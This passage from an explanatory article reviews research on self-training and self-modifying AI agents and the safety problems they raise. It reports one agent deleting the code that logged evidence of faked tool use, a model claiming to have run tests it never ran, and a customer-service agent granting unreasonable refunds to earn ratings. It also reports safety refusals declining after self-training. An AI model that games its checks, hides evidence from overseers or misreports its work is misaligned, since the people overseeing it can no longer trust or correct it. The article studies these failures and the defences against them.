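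Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next occupant instead of itself. In the game, this brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. Moving the learners didn't help in the news simulation, where the copies had developed different readerships.

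### An agent that edited out the evidence

An agent that can rewrite its own program can more directly change how designers judge it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a coding agent built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. The system archives working versions, and later versions can branch from any of them. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%.

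In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to correct a form of dishonesty. During long tasks, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes claimed to have run a test and reported a result without running anything. To detect this, the program added special markers to its log whenever the model used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2. It earned the first point for avoiding detected imitation and the second for actually using tools.

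The run lasted 150 rounds. One version scored 1.67 legitimately, after its predecessors had improved the logs and tried ways of removing invented tool results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

This was reward hacking rather than the adoption of a new goal, because the system selected versions by the same score throughout. But the agent had removed evidence the designers needed to tell whether it was achieving their goal. The detector was hidden from the agent, and Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agent could see it, though they don't report by how much. A single example also can't establish how often self-modifying agents do this.

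### A model that wrote about outsmarting humans

A worrying passage in the reasoning of Absolute Zero's Llama model is even weaker evidence of a new goal. At training step 132, while inventing a programming puzzle, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that self-play systems still need oversight.

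A text about outsmarting the people and machines who attempt the puzzle is close to what the model had been asked for, even if its tone is alarming. The proposer's instructions called for a puzzle that would serve as an IQ test for a "test subject" and demand deep reasoning, and the proposer earned the most reward for puzzles the solver rarely got right. Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages, but a few passages can't show whether training made them more common. A better test would compare how often the model writes such things before and after training, including when nobody has asked for a difficult puzzle, and check whether it acts on them.

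In the break-ins to outside computer systems that Anthropic reported in September 2026, its Claude models were pursuing tasks that testers had assigned, so the break-ins aren't evidence about self-set goals either.

### Safety after self-training

Researchers have better evidence that self-training can weaken behaviour that designers had established. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute Zero models with seven and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests. Every model gave fewer safe responses after self-training. When the researchers repeated the training on two seven-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

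Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found that models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests did so much less often after self-training. They trained three models for 500 steps with each of two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, and tested them on 520 requests. These are the refusal rates under EVOL-RL.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
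| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Results were similar under Absolute Zero, and most of the decline came in the first 200 steps. The models had practised reasoning tasks and received no reward for refusing or complying.

A model that complies with a harmful request is doing what the user asked, so a lower refusal rate doesn't mean that the model has acquired a goal of its own. Self-direction may not have caused the lower rate either, since Liu and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can also weaken safety. To tell whether self-direction or further training is responsible, researchers would need to train the same model for the same number of steps on problems written by people.

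A model can also look less safe because it has become more skilled. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, which is a clear loss of safety. It also began to click buttons on a phishing website, but in the example they describe, the original agent had avoided the dangerous button only because it got stuck after clicking the text box.

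An agent can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent summaries of strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent kept a memory of its actions and the ratings they received. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 of 100, when it suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a replaced objective, since the agent was now pursuing high ratings at the company's expense. But the designers had chosen the ratings as feedback, so the agent had found a bad way to satisfy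 their measure.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which records of past ratings favoured a harmful shortcut. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the records. A misleading history can therefore strongly influence a model, but the test did not measure how often an agent would accumulate such a history by itself.

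### What designers can hold fixed

Designers can limit which goals an agent may choose. People could review a fixed list like MAGELLAN's in advance, but not the goals that Habitats keeps generating. But a fixed list doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the intended goals. CoinRun had only one intended goal, and varying the training levels helped the agent learn it.

The tests of success also need protection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the detector was hidden from the agent, but the agent could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. A separate program could have kept a log of tool use that the agent had no permission to change. Filters on training data can keep out invalid exercises, but they don't check whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

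Liu and colleagues tried to hold part of the model itself steady. They looked for internal features that contributed to refusals across three collections of harmful prompts, and identified between 1.2% and 1.8% of the features they examined. Switching these off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing random sets of the same size had no consistent effect. During self-training they then added a penalty for changes in these features:

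$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D$$

The goal of training is to increase L. The first term is the usual self-training objective, D measures how far the chosen features have moved from their original activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at reasoning about as much as without it. Replacing the penalty with a reward for safe answers prevented only part of the decline and reduced the gains in reasoning. With the penalty, refusals also stayed above 95% in longer runs of up to 5,000 steps and with a nine-billion-parameter model.

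This is the strongest evidence here for a safeguard during self-training, but it has limits. The paper gives two values for λ, 0.1 and 0.8, and large values made the model refuse more harmless requests. At 0.8, it reports only that these refusals stayed below 18%. Refusing harmful requests is also much narrower than having the right goals, and the method protects only behaviours that designers have already identified.

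Repairs after training have been less successful. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. They also instructed the coding agent with a memory to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering little more than a quarter of what it had lost.

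Permissions limit what an agent can do if its goals go wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran their self-modifying agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and kept the rules for choosing which versions to modify fixed. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents, which had been improving mainly at coding. They didn't run the agents without the restrictions, so the result can't show how much the restrictions helped.

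Human reviewers can catch changes that a score misses. Zhang and colleagues monitored changes to the code and recorded which version each agent came from, so they could trace the perfect score to the deleted markers. Reviewing every change takes time, so designers may be tempted to let the agent approve its own. Shao and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by hiding malicious code in popular software projects and asking models to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of the six models, refused 7.28% of the projects. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% but still accepted nearly a third.
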